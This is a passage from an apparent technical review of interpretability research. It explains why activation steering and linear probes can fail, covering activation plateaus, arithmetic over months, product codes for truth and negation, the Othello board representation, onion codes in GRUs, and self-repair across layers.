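The gaps between days remained in web text once the team removed the effect of context that moved all seven days together. Across nearly 33,000 excerpts that ended in a weekday, the activations for each day had a spread of 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the gaps at first seemed filled. Most of this spread came from the shared context. When the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with every other day and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the spread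 fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters remained.

Gupta and colleagues don't regard the circle as an accident of plotting, but they concede that nobody knows whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces. They also concede that joining the seven averages another way might give different results at the points between them. Most importantly, there are only seven weekdays, so one would expect separate states for them more than for colour or temperature. The ages and numerical means of the previous section could still lie on continuous curves.

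### How plateaus hide a steering effect

Language models commonly have what researchers call activation plateaus, regions where a small change to an activation has little effect on later layers or on the output. Sudden jumps separate these plateaus.

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described plateaus in GPT-2 small, where rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the next-token probabilities until the angle reached about 40°. To turn an activation that far, a vector added at right angles to it must be 84 percent as long as the activation.

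Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one prompt's activation to another's in a straight line, as ordinary steering does. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. For similar prompts, such as two sentences that differed only in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. Untrained models had almost no such plateaus, and the boundaries between plateaus became sharper with more training and in larger models. They mentioned Gemma as an exception, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models.

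*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter, and their boundaries sharper, the more layers lay between the change and the measurement. This would explain why the weekday ring looks stepped when the change is made at layer 2 and smooth when it is made at layer 28, where only a few layers remain. The paper traced the plateaus to the feedforward blocks (MLPs), which process each token separately. Holding the output of these blocks constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to attention made little difference.

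Steering can fail even when the model uses the concept and the direction is right, because the activation may sit on a plateau, where small changes don't affect the answer. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a ring and the model switches from one day to the next exactly halfway, at 25.7°. Rotating every activation by 20° would change none of the seven answers, but rotating by 30° would change all of them. Someone who tested only the smaller rotation would find no effect. Measuring the slope of the model's output at the starting point would also be misleading, because the slope there is close to zero.

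Researchers can try several steering strengths, but the right range is hard to guess. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that, on one measure, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive. A strength that works for sentiment may therefore be far too low for another feature.

They also tested whether it matters if a vector mixes several concepts. They modelled the downstream effect of a push v as a function of

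Σ wᵢ|fᵢ·v|ᵖ

where fᵢ·v is the part of the push along concept i and wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to that concept. If p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive concepts leaves the plateau as easily as a pure direction. If p is larger, the mixture needs a stronger push. They measured about 2.3 for difference-of-means directions and about 2 for random ones.

With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two such concepts needs only about 5 percent more strength. If the formula extends to 100 concepts, a vector spread evenly over them needs about 35 percent more. A vector that picks up many incidental differences should therefore have a weaker effect, but this alone would rarely explain a complete failure.

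The usual explanation for plateaus is error correction. A model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap slightly, and the model would have to suppress the resulting noise. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues argue in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) that later layers pull disturbed activations back towards the kind that real text produces. On their account, steering works when it moves an activation into a different region, or basin, where the later layers then keep it.

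In Llama 3 8B Instruct, researchers found two basins along the refusal direction, one for refusals and one for compliant answers. Moving an activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They also chose the steering strength for each input so that the activation landed in the target basin. When steering from English to Chinese, this produced 19 percent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 percent more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength. With a fixed strength, some activations may never leave their basin while others overshoot, so the average effect may look small even though the direction is right.

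### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not start at August and rotate six steps around a circle of months, although such questions are a natural place to use one.

The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add months by moving around a circle. It was right every time when the sum stayed within the year, but only 55 percent of the time when the sum passed December. On a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May, because both are moves of four months.

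The team used distributed alignment search to find where the model adds, training subspaces that they could patch at the last token of the question. Just before the feedforward block of layer 18, patching either the starting day or the number of days separately changed the answer as predicted in over 98 percent of trials. Just after the block, they could no longer patch the starting day cleanly, but could patch the answer with the same success. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

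Trained subspaces can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works, so patching between two different tasks gives more convincing evidence. When the team copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across questions about months, weekdays and hours, such patches gave the expected answer at least 40 percent of the time. On the month questions, they did about as well as the model does without intervention.

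Patching in the other direction, from questions about months into addition problems, rules out a circle of twelve months. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would share a point on such a circle, but after the team copied the subspace, the model gave different numbers for them. It gave the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. Even when the subspace came from month questions that the model had got wrong, the patched model gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly and failed only to turn the sum into a month.

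The sum does lie on circles, but they have different periods. Each number n appears at the angle 2πn/T on six circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 share a position on the first three circles but lie opposite each other on the circle with period 20. The model uses this code for ordinary decimal numbers as well as for months and hours.

In the feedforward block of layer 18, 28 neurons (0.2 percent of the block) perform most of this computation. They fall into groups, one for each period. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off the rest of the block reduced it only to 86 percent.

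The team also steered with these circles, which they found using probes trained only on addition. They moved the activations for questions about months, weekdays and hours to the angles of a chosen number, and on average the model gave the matching answer. But they had to place the new points ten times as far from the centre as the original ones. Even then, the results varied from prompt to prompt, and steering mostly failed for "three months after January". The team suspects that these circles alone don't fully override the rest of the computation. At the original distance, the intervention might therefore have seemed to fail even though the model uses these circles.

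The evidence is less clear for weekdays than for months. When the team patched activations from weekday questions into addition questions, the results were four too high, as if Monday were 5. Steering gave the most consistent results when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The team say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days, but switching off the addition neurons affected its answers to weekday questions too. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't establish how the model turns a sum back into a month or a day.

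### Where the circle matters

This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, in which writing a new day onto the circle changed the answer. They made the change at the day's own token, where the circle represents the day named in the question. Any method of addition, including base-10 addition, would then start from the new day.

Whole-state patching in *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that the number of days reaches the last token at around layer 15 and the starting day by layer 18, after which patching the day's own token has no effect. The addition takes place at the last token, where the team couldn't reliably find a weekday circle until layers 22 to 25. That later circle represents the answer and is the one Wurgaft and colleagues steered.

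Engels and colleagues found that the model's answer depends mainly on the angle. This result is also consistent with seven separate states, because seven wedge-shaped regions would produce the same picture as a continuous angle.

Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of question and steered at both tokens, along the ring of starting days at one and the ring of answers at the other. Without steering, Llama answers about 92 percent of these questions correctly. The table combines their results with those for the train's departure time.

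| Question | Where they moved along the ring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What day is two days after Monday? | Day's token, up to layer 14 | Intended answer in about 70% of trials |
| What day is two days after Monday? | Day's token, from layer 22 | No success |
| What day is two days after Monday? | Last token, before layer 18 | No success |
| What day is two days after Monday? | Last token, layer 31 | Intended answer in 83% of trials |
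| At what time does the train leave on Wednesday? | Day's token, layers 2 to 28 | Hour changes by less than 0.02 |

The train result is the most informative failure because the same experiment rules out several other explanations. An equally long push off the ring changed the hour, so the push was strong enough and the site affects the answer. A plateau is also an unlikely cause, since the model is most sensitive to moves along the ring at the halfway point between two days. The remaining explanation is that the model doesn't use the position on the ring to work out the hour. This isn't evidence against the ring as a representation of the day, or evidence that time of day is a nonlinear concept.

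The failure at the last token before layer 18 has a simpler cause, which is that the model hasn't yet computed the answer there. Immediately after layer 18, the answer is present and can be changed by intervening on an eight-dimensional linear subspace, but probes still can't reliably find the weekday circle. A researcher who looked only for that circle could miss the answer in these layers and wrongly conclude that it was absent or nonlinear.

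## Can a concept be encoded so that no single direction carries it?

The weekdays, character counts and sums discussed in the previous sections all lie in linear subspaces, so patching the right subspace can change them even when adding a fixed vector cannot. Other codes are harder to work with because the meaning of one direction may depend on where the activation lies along another, or because several values may share a direction and differ only in magnitude.

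### The product of two signs

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and a concept is present when their product is positive. The concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have their mean at (0, 0), so the difference-of-means vector is zero. A later layer that multiplies the two coordinates could still detect the concept perfectly.

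An experimenter who wants a nonzero vector has to get it some other way. Take (0, 2), which raises only the second coordinate.

| Start | Concept | After adding (0, 2) | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | present | (1, 3) | present |
| (1, −1) | absent | (1, 1) | present |
| (−1, 1) | absent | (−1, 3) | absent |
| (−1, −1) | present | (−1, 1) | absent |

The vector adds the concept in one of the four cases, removes it in another and leaves the other two unchanged. The number of cases with the concept stays at two, so the average effect is zero even though half of the cases changed.

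Splitting the cases by their first coordinate explains the result. The difference of means is (0, 2) where that coordinate is 1 and (0, −2) where it is −1. Each vector works for its own half, but the two cancel when the halves are pooled. Pooling also hurts linear probes, because no straight line puts more than three of the four points on the correct side.

Adding a long enough vector can force the concept to one value. For example, adding (3, 3) makes both coordinates positive at all four points, much as a long push towards Friday turned every day into Friday. But this also erases the original signs, which the model may need for something else.

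No fixed vector can reverse the concept everywhere. If the vector is too short to change the sign of any coordinate, the concept keeps its value at every point. If it is long enough to give one coordinate the same sign at every point, two points that started with opposite values of the concept end up with the same value. Multiplying the second coordinate by −1 does reverse the concept everywhere, but like the rotation by one day, this requires a matrix.

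Patching the whole plane copies both signs as well as the concept. If the model also uses the signs separately, no linear subspace contains only the concept, and the code is nonlinear in the strong sense.

### Truth and the word "not"

Language models need something like this product whenever a sentence contains "not". Because Paris is in France, "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. Let f be 1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The sentence is true when fp = 1. A model that stored only f and p would represent truth with the four-point code.

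Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported something close to this for truth in *Truth is Universal* (2024). Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, but a two-dimensional subspace separated true from false for both kinds of statement. Other researchers have since looked for the same pattern in more models and layers.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured it in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Let t_A be the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Any two such vectors split into a part they share and a part on which they disagree:

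t_A = g + q and t_N = g − q

Here g is half the sum of the two vectors and q is half their difference. Along g, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along q, affirmative true statements lie on one side and negated true statements on the other, so q follows the product of truth and polarity. That product is f, which represents whether Paris and France match.

Vicidomini scored each direction by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. An axis fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked false negated statements above true ones about 92% of the time. The general direction g scored 0.954 on the negated statements. Truth therefore had its own direction at that layer, and the first axis had mixed it with q.

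Both g and g + q separate the true affirmative statements from the false ones, so those statements gave no reason to prefer g. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that a probe's failure to generalise doesn't prove that no general direction exists, since the researchers may not have found it.

The geometry also suggests how steering with these vectors would work. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so if the two are equally long, adding t_A to a negated statement would move it about 41 percent of a full step towards "false". A difference-of-means vector from an even mix of affirmative and negated statements is g. Adding g would move both kinds towards "true", but only by 29 percent of a full step, so a full step would need about 3.4 times the strength.

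Some researchers build a vector from the dominant direction of the differences between paired activations instead of the mean difference. For mixed pairs, Vicidomini found that this direction was nearly parallel to q (cosine 0.959) but not to g (cosine 0.157). Such a vector would push affirmative and negated statements in opposite directions.

A model comes closer to the pure product code at some layers than at others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10 of 32, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but misclassified almost all negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both.

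At layer 7, q accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and g for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had analysed, each accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers, g accounted for more than q. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is an intermediate stage before the model represents truth along a single direction.

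A failed truth vector at layer 7 is therefore hard to classify. The layer may encode truth nonlinearly, since a nonlinear probe could multiply f and p there to get the truth of every statement. Or the model may not have computed the product yet, in which case the layer contains f and p but not truth. Poulis and colleagues take the second view. Either way, an experimenter would do better to steer at a later layer than to look for a better vector at layer 7.

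Larger and newer models seem more likely to develop a shared direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. They counted any score above chance as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The team used only one layer per model, so some of the failures may come from probing a layer before the transition.

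Even a direction that works for both kinds of statement may not work for every prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. They studied only probes, so it is still unclear how much this affects steering.

The model may also have a truth direction that it doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that probes could read the truth of statements with and without "not" almost perfectly in every model tested, including six base models, which hadn't yet been trained as assistants. Several of the base models still didn't use this information in their answers, and assistant training fixed this. If steering with a truth vector failed in such a base model, the concept would be present but unused.

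Polarity, the other factor in the product, seems easy to steer. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a vector built from English sentences added negation in at least 85.6 percent of cases in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, and removed it in at least 88 percent, across three models. Negation makes true statements false and false statements true. If someone judged this vector by the share of statements that are true, starting with equal numbers of true and false ones, they would see little change even though most of the statements had switched truth value.

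However, opposite reactions in two groups don't prove that a concept has a product code. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma 3 4B did so when the correct answer was already likelier, but favoured the wrong answer when that was likelier. The vector apparently strengthened whichever answer was ahead, so it may never have represented correctness. Either a product code or this kind of strengthening could explain why some inputs respond in reverse to vectors for personality traits.

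### A game board that looked nonlinear

The best-known claim that a transformer encodes information nonlinearly involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal just 0.01 percent of the time.

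The team then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 percent of squares, not much better than their 26.7 percent error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes (small neural networks) reduced the error to 1.7 percent. Their error on the untrained network was more than 25 percent, so they were not computing the board from a record of the moves.

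The team also used the nonlinear probes to change the network's representation of the board. They used gradient descent to adjust each activation until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated this in several layers, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12.

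This was strong evidence by the usual standards. A linear method had failed where a nonlinear one succeeded, an untrained network had served as a control, and an intervention had shown that the network used the information. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear code in the same network by relabeling the discs. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of labeling it black or white.

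| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc's black/white label is its mine/yours label multiplied by a sign for whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when mp = 1. The network stores m along a direction for each square. Black discs lie at the "mine" end of that direction on Black's turns and at the "yours" end on White's turns, so the means for black and white discs over all turns are roughly the same, as in the four-point example.

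The accuracy of 75 percent fits this explanation well. About 53 percent of squares are empty, since always answering "empty" is wrong 47 percent of the time. A probe that identified every empty square and picked the colour of the others at random would be right on 53 + 23.5 = 76.5 percent of squares. The linear probes in both studies scored between 75 and 80 percent, about as expected if they could hardly read colour. A nonlinear probe can do better because it can read both m and whose turn it is, and multiply them.

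Ordinary steering worked with the new labels. Nanda and colleagues chose a square and added a fixed vector for its "mine", "yours" or "empty" state to the residual stream at each layer.

| Change to one square | Errors, no edit | Errors, gradient edit | Errors, added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Steering required adding the vector in enough layers, perhaps because information from earlier layers otherwise survived. It also worked late in a game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, although by then the network often predicted the legal moves in a layer before the one where the full board could be read.

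The earlier intervention could not have exposed the mistake. On any single move, pushing a square towards "black" is the same as pushing it towards "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, and gradient descent found the right direction for each activation. A fixed vector for "black" built from all turns would have been close to zero, and one built only from Black's turns would have pushed the square towards "white" on White's turns.

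In a sense, this network does encode a disc's colour nonlinearly. But colour is irrelevant to its task, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Nanda and colleagues compare this to finding a neuron in a model of gravity that represents the square of the distance between two objects. One could call that a nonlinear code for distance, or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

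### Storing a sequence by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found the same kind of failure, but new labels did not fully resolve it. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network whose only memory is a single vector passed from one token to the next. Gates, numbers between 0 and 1, control how much each new token changes each entry of the vector.

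The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Their vectors ranged from 48 to 1,024 entries. The networks with 48 entries repeated 95 percent of sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 or more repeated all of them correctly.

The team first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of distributed alignment search that learned which dimensions belonged to which position. They patched some positions from another sequence and checked whether the network then produced the expected mixture of the two. They next tried the same method with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and then an intervention based on magnitude. The table gives the share of trials in which the network produced the expected sequence.

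| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The idea of magnitude came from looking at the gates. In the widest network, groups of gates closed abruptly at different positions, which froze each symbol in its own part of the vector. At width 64, all the gates closed gradually together, so each new symbol entered the same space at a smaller scale.

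A simplified model from the same study shows how a network can read such a code. Each symbol has one direction, x, wherever it occurs, and its size depends on its position:

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + 0.064x₄ + …

All the later terms together are at most two thirds the size of the first, so a classifier can identify the first symbol. The network outputs this symbol, receives it back as its next input, and subtracts x₁ from h, which leaves the second symbol's term as the largest. The team calls this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

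A one-dimensional example with two symbols shows what this means for steering. Let A be 1 and B be −1. The sequence AB is then encoded as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and BA as −0.6. The four possible sequences lie along a line in the order BB, BA, AB, AA, so the second symbol alternates B, A, B, A. A linear probe for the second symbol can classify at most three of the four correctly.

But for the second symbol, the mean is 0.4 when the symbol is A and −0.4 when it is B, so the difference of means gives a steering vector of 0.8.

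| Sequence | Value | After adding 0.8 | Network reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | −1.4 | −0.6 | BA |
| AB | 0.6 | 1.4 | AA |
| AA | 1.4 | 2.2 | AA |
| BA | −0.6 | 0.2 | AB |

The vector changes the second symbol from B to A, as intended, in both sequences that had a B there. But it also turns BA into AB, so a sequence whose second symbol was already right now has both symbols wrong. In an ordinary linear code, steering toward a concept that is already present would usually do no harm.

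Steering at a strength of 2 instead of 0.8 changes the first symbol from B to A and leaves the second unchanged. In this code, the vector's direction selects the symbols and its length selects the position, so an experimenter who raised the strength to get a clearer effect would start to edit a different part of the sequence.

The team's magnitude intervention is also an addition. To replace the symbol at position j, it adds

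sⱼ(E_new − E_old)

where E_new and E_old are learned vectors for the new and old symbols and sⱼ is a learned scale for the position, which can differ between entries of the vector. So a code can be nonlinear in the strong sense and still respond to a well-chosen added vector, provided one knows which symbol is already there. The scale matters, because accuracy at width 64 fell from 87 to 21 percent when the team no longer let the intervention learn how it changed with position.

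A control experiment tested whether the linear method failed because it is bad at finding small subspaces. It used networks that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence, so they could not remove the symbols one by one. At width 64, these networks solved the task, and the linear method with pairs succeeded in 95 percent of trials, compared with 1 percent for the ordinary network of the same width.

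The control doesn't cover width 48, where the linear method reached only 18 percent. The network without feedback had trouble learning the task at that width, so the low score is weak evidence about the method. The evidence for a magnitude code is therefore stronger at width 64 than at width 48, even though the scores look almost the same.

The magnitude intervention's success doesn't by itself show that a network uses a magnitude code, because the intervention also scored 94 percent at width 1,024, where the linear method was perfect. The team suspects that the intervention's learned scales can imitate the widest network's gates, which also close in order. This is a mild case of a wider problem, that a flexible enough intervention can succeed whatever code the network uses.

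At width 64, a linear probe recovered 1 percent of sequences from the ordinary network, and a small, general nonlinear probe recovered only 4 percent. A probe designed to extract one symbol at a time recovered 97 percent. The general nonlinear probe recovered 95 percent in the control network, so it could read a sequence from 64 numbers. Someone who had tried only the two standard probes on the ordinary network might have concluded that it hadn't stored the sequence at all.

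### Do large language models use magnitude in this way?

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the GRU as the only example of an onion representation. The survey's other nonlinear examples include spirals, which researchers have reported in language models for numbers in addition problems and for the chemical elements. A spiral is a curve that fits in a few dimensions, so it is closer to the ring of weekdays than to the onion.

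The absence of onion codes from that list is weak evidence that they don't occur, because most of the field's tools would not detect one. Linear probes, subspace patching and sparse autoencoders are all designed to find directions or subspaces, and at width 64 even a general nonlinear probe recovered almost nothing. Csordás and colleagues think transformers could develop such codes, but they did not test any transformers.

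Onion representations are less useful in a transformer than in a GRU, because a GRU has to carry the whole sequence in one vector, while a transformer can access the vectors of earlier tokens. An onion representation can also be read only in a fixed order, which suits repeating a list but not answering a question about its seventh item. Onion representations seem more likely to be found in newer recurrent designs such as state space models, which also compress the past into a fixed amount of memory.

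Csordás and colleagues point out that language models also have to fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream. In their task, nine positions and 30 symbols would take 270 directions in a linear code but only 30 in an onion. But lack of room can't be the whole explanation, since the control network of width 64 succeeded with a linear code. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result that the number of features a linear code can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers can read them only with weighted sums.

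Some evidence suggests that the length of activations matters in language models. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) altered activations in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small model. They either rotated each activation in a random direction or changed only its length, moving it the same distance in both cases.

Changing the length of activations damaged grammar much more than rotating them did. When the team moved activations by about a quarter of their usual length, changing the length reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement ("the dogs run" against "the dogs runs") from 89.5 to 69.1 percent, while rotation reduced it to 87.9 percent. But rotation did 5.4 times as much damage as changing the length to next-word prediction in ordinary text.

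This doesn't show that the model stores grammatical number in the length of its activations. Transformer layers rescale their input to a standard size before processing it, so the next layer works with much the same input when an activation is longer. But the added length changes how much later layers' additions count relative to what was already in the stream, and that could upset agreement even if the model doesn't encode number in length. Vardhan and Teja also saw a different pattern in models that use RMSNorm, the kind of rescaling used in Llama.

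### Same failure, opposite explanations

Linear methods at first failed on both the Othello network and the small GRUs, although all of these networks plainly used the information. With the right labels, linear methods worked on Othello. Csordás and colleagues also changed the labels for the GRUs, from single symbols to pairs. This raised the linear method's success from 18 to 97 percent at width 256, a result much like Othello's, but made no difference at widths 48 and 64.

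The failure of two sets of labels would be weak evidence for a nonlinear code, because nobody can try every possible set. The evidence for the width-64 network is stronger because the team also saw its gates close gradually, showed that the linear method could work at that width, and built a probe from the proposed mechanism that read nearly every sequence. Li and colleagues had a probe that worked on the Othello network, but no explanation of what it computed and no comparable account of how the network would store a board nonlinearly.

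The results from the general nonlinear probes may also help explain why a linear probe fails. The Othello probe classified single squares almost perfectly, while the GRU probe recovered 4 percent of whole sequences, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a small network can multiply two signs more easily than it can remove nine symbols one at a time. When a linear probe fails and a simple nonlinear one succeeds, a good first guess is that a second variable is missing.

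That guess is easy to test when a steering vector fails. The experimenter can split the inputs by a variable that might matter, such as whose turn it is or whether the sentence contains "not", and build a separate vector for each group. They can then check whether the vectors point in opposite directions and whether each one works in its own group.

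## What happens when a concept is spread over layers and positions?

Unlike the small GRUs, a transformer can hold the same concept in many activations, at different tokens and layers. Editing one of these activations may do very little, even if each encodes the concept linearly and the steering vector points in exactly the right direction.

### Eight small contributions, or two copies

Suppose a later layer adds up the evidence for a concept from eight sites. Each site contributes 0 if the concept is absent and 1 if it is present, so the total is either 0 or 8. An edit that perfectly switches the concept on at one site raises the total from 0 to 1, an eighth of the full effect.

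If the model answers "yes" only when the total is above 4, that edit changes no answers. Someone who tested the eight sites one at a time would find no effect at any of them, although together they determine the answer. Editing five of them at once would change it, and so would a push five times as strong at one site, if the model still worked normally that far from its usual activations.

Suppose the model holds two copies of a concept at different sites, and either copy is enough to switch a behaviour on. If both copies are off, adding a steering vector at one site would switch the behaviour on. But subtracting the vector at that site when both copies are on would not switch the behaviour off, because the other copy would still be active.

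In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the term OR gate for a case where either of two copies is enough to produce a behaviour. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both parts, so editing one part can turn it off but not on. They therefore distinguish two directions of patching. Copying activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether a site is sufficient, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. An experimenter who patches one site at a time can miss both copies in an OR gate by testing only for necessity, or both parts of an AND gate by testing only for sufficiency.

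If a steering vector changes a behaviour in only one direction, that doesn't prove the concept has two copies, since a vector also can't raise a behaviour that already occurs every time. The best starting point is prompts where the behaviour occurs only some of the time.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) studies how models detect that someone has steered them, and finds that detection does not depend on any few attention heads in one layer. Removing the five heads that contributed most at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3 percent. Many heads may each contribute a little, or others may take over when some are removed.

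### Copies at other positions

Attention can copy a concept to later positions. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. After the first layer, editing the activation at "Nobel" has no effect, because the neuron reads the copy. A probe would still find the concept at its original position.

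Text generation adds a new position with each token, and a change to one token doesn't automatically apply to the next. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) finds an apparent effect on the following token but attributes it to overlap between the stretches of text it measured. It recommends repeating the edit throughout generation.

### Later layers that push back

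Later layers can also counteract an edit at the same position. The best-known evidence is the Hydra effect, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer.

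Later layers made up for much of the damage. This effect was strongest when the damage was in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, so it hadn't learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

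Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the removed head's contribution.

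Some of this repair happens without a backup component. Removing a head usually shrinks the activation. The final normalisation rescales the activation to a standard size, so it enlarges what remains, including the other evidence for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for 30 percent of the repair.

These experiments don't show whether backups switch on after damage or were working all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this by gradually removing a signal that four models used to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. The team moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value for the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict at each step.

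A backup that switches on would contribute the same amount until the signal fell below some level, then jump. Instead the contributions followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where γ is the strength of the coupling. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they already opposed the main signal in the undamaged model, and removing the signal also removed their opposition. The other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the contributions at steps the team had held back (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far below the earlier estimate, though they studied one task rather than ordinary text.

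When neurons oppose a push in proportion to its strength, they cancel the same fraction of it at every strength. This should make a good steering vector look weak, but the vector would look useless only if the opposing neurons together happened to cancel the whole push.

Complete cancellation may still happen along some directions. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they increased a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

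They then approximated the next layer by a matrix J, which is accurate for small changes. A push Δ becomes

Δ + JΔ

after that layer. For directions with JΔ = −Δ, nothing remains of the push. For directions with JΔ = 0.5Δ, it grows by half. Along the main directions of a layer's contribution, the team found clusters near both values. Two equally long steering vectors could therefore have very different effects, depending on how the next layer treats their directions.

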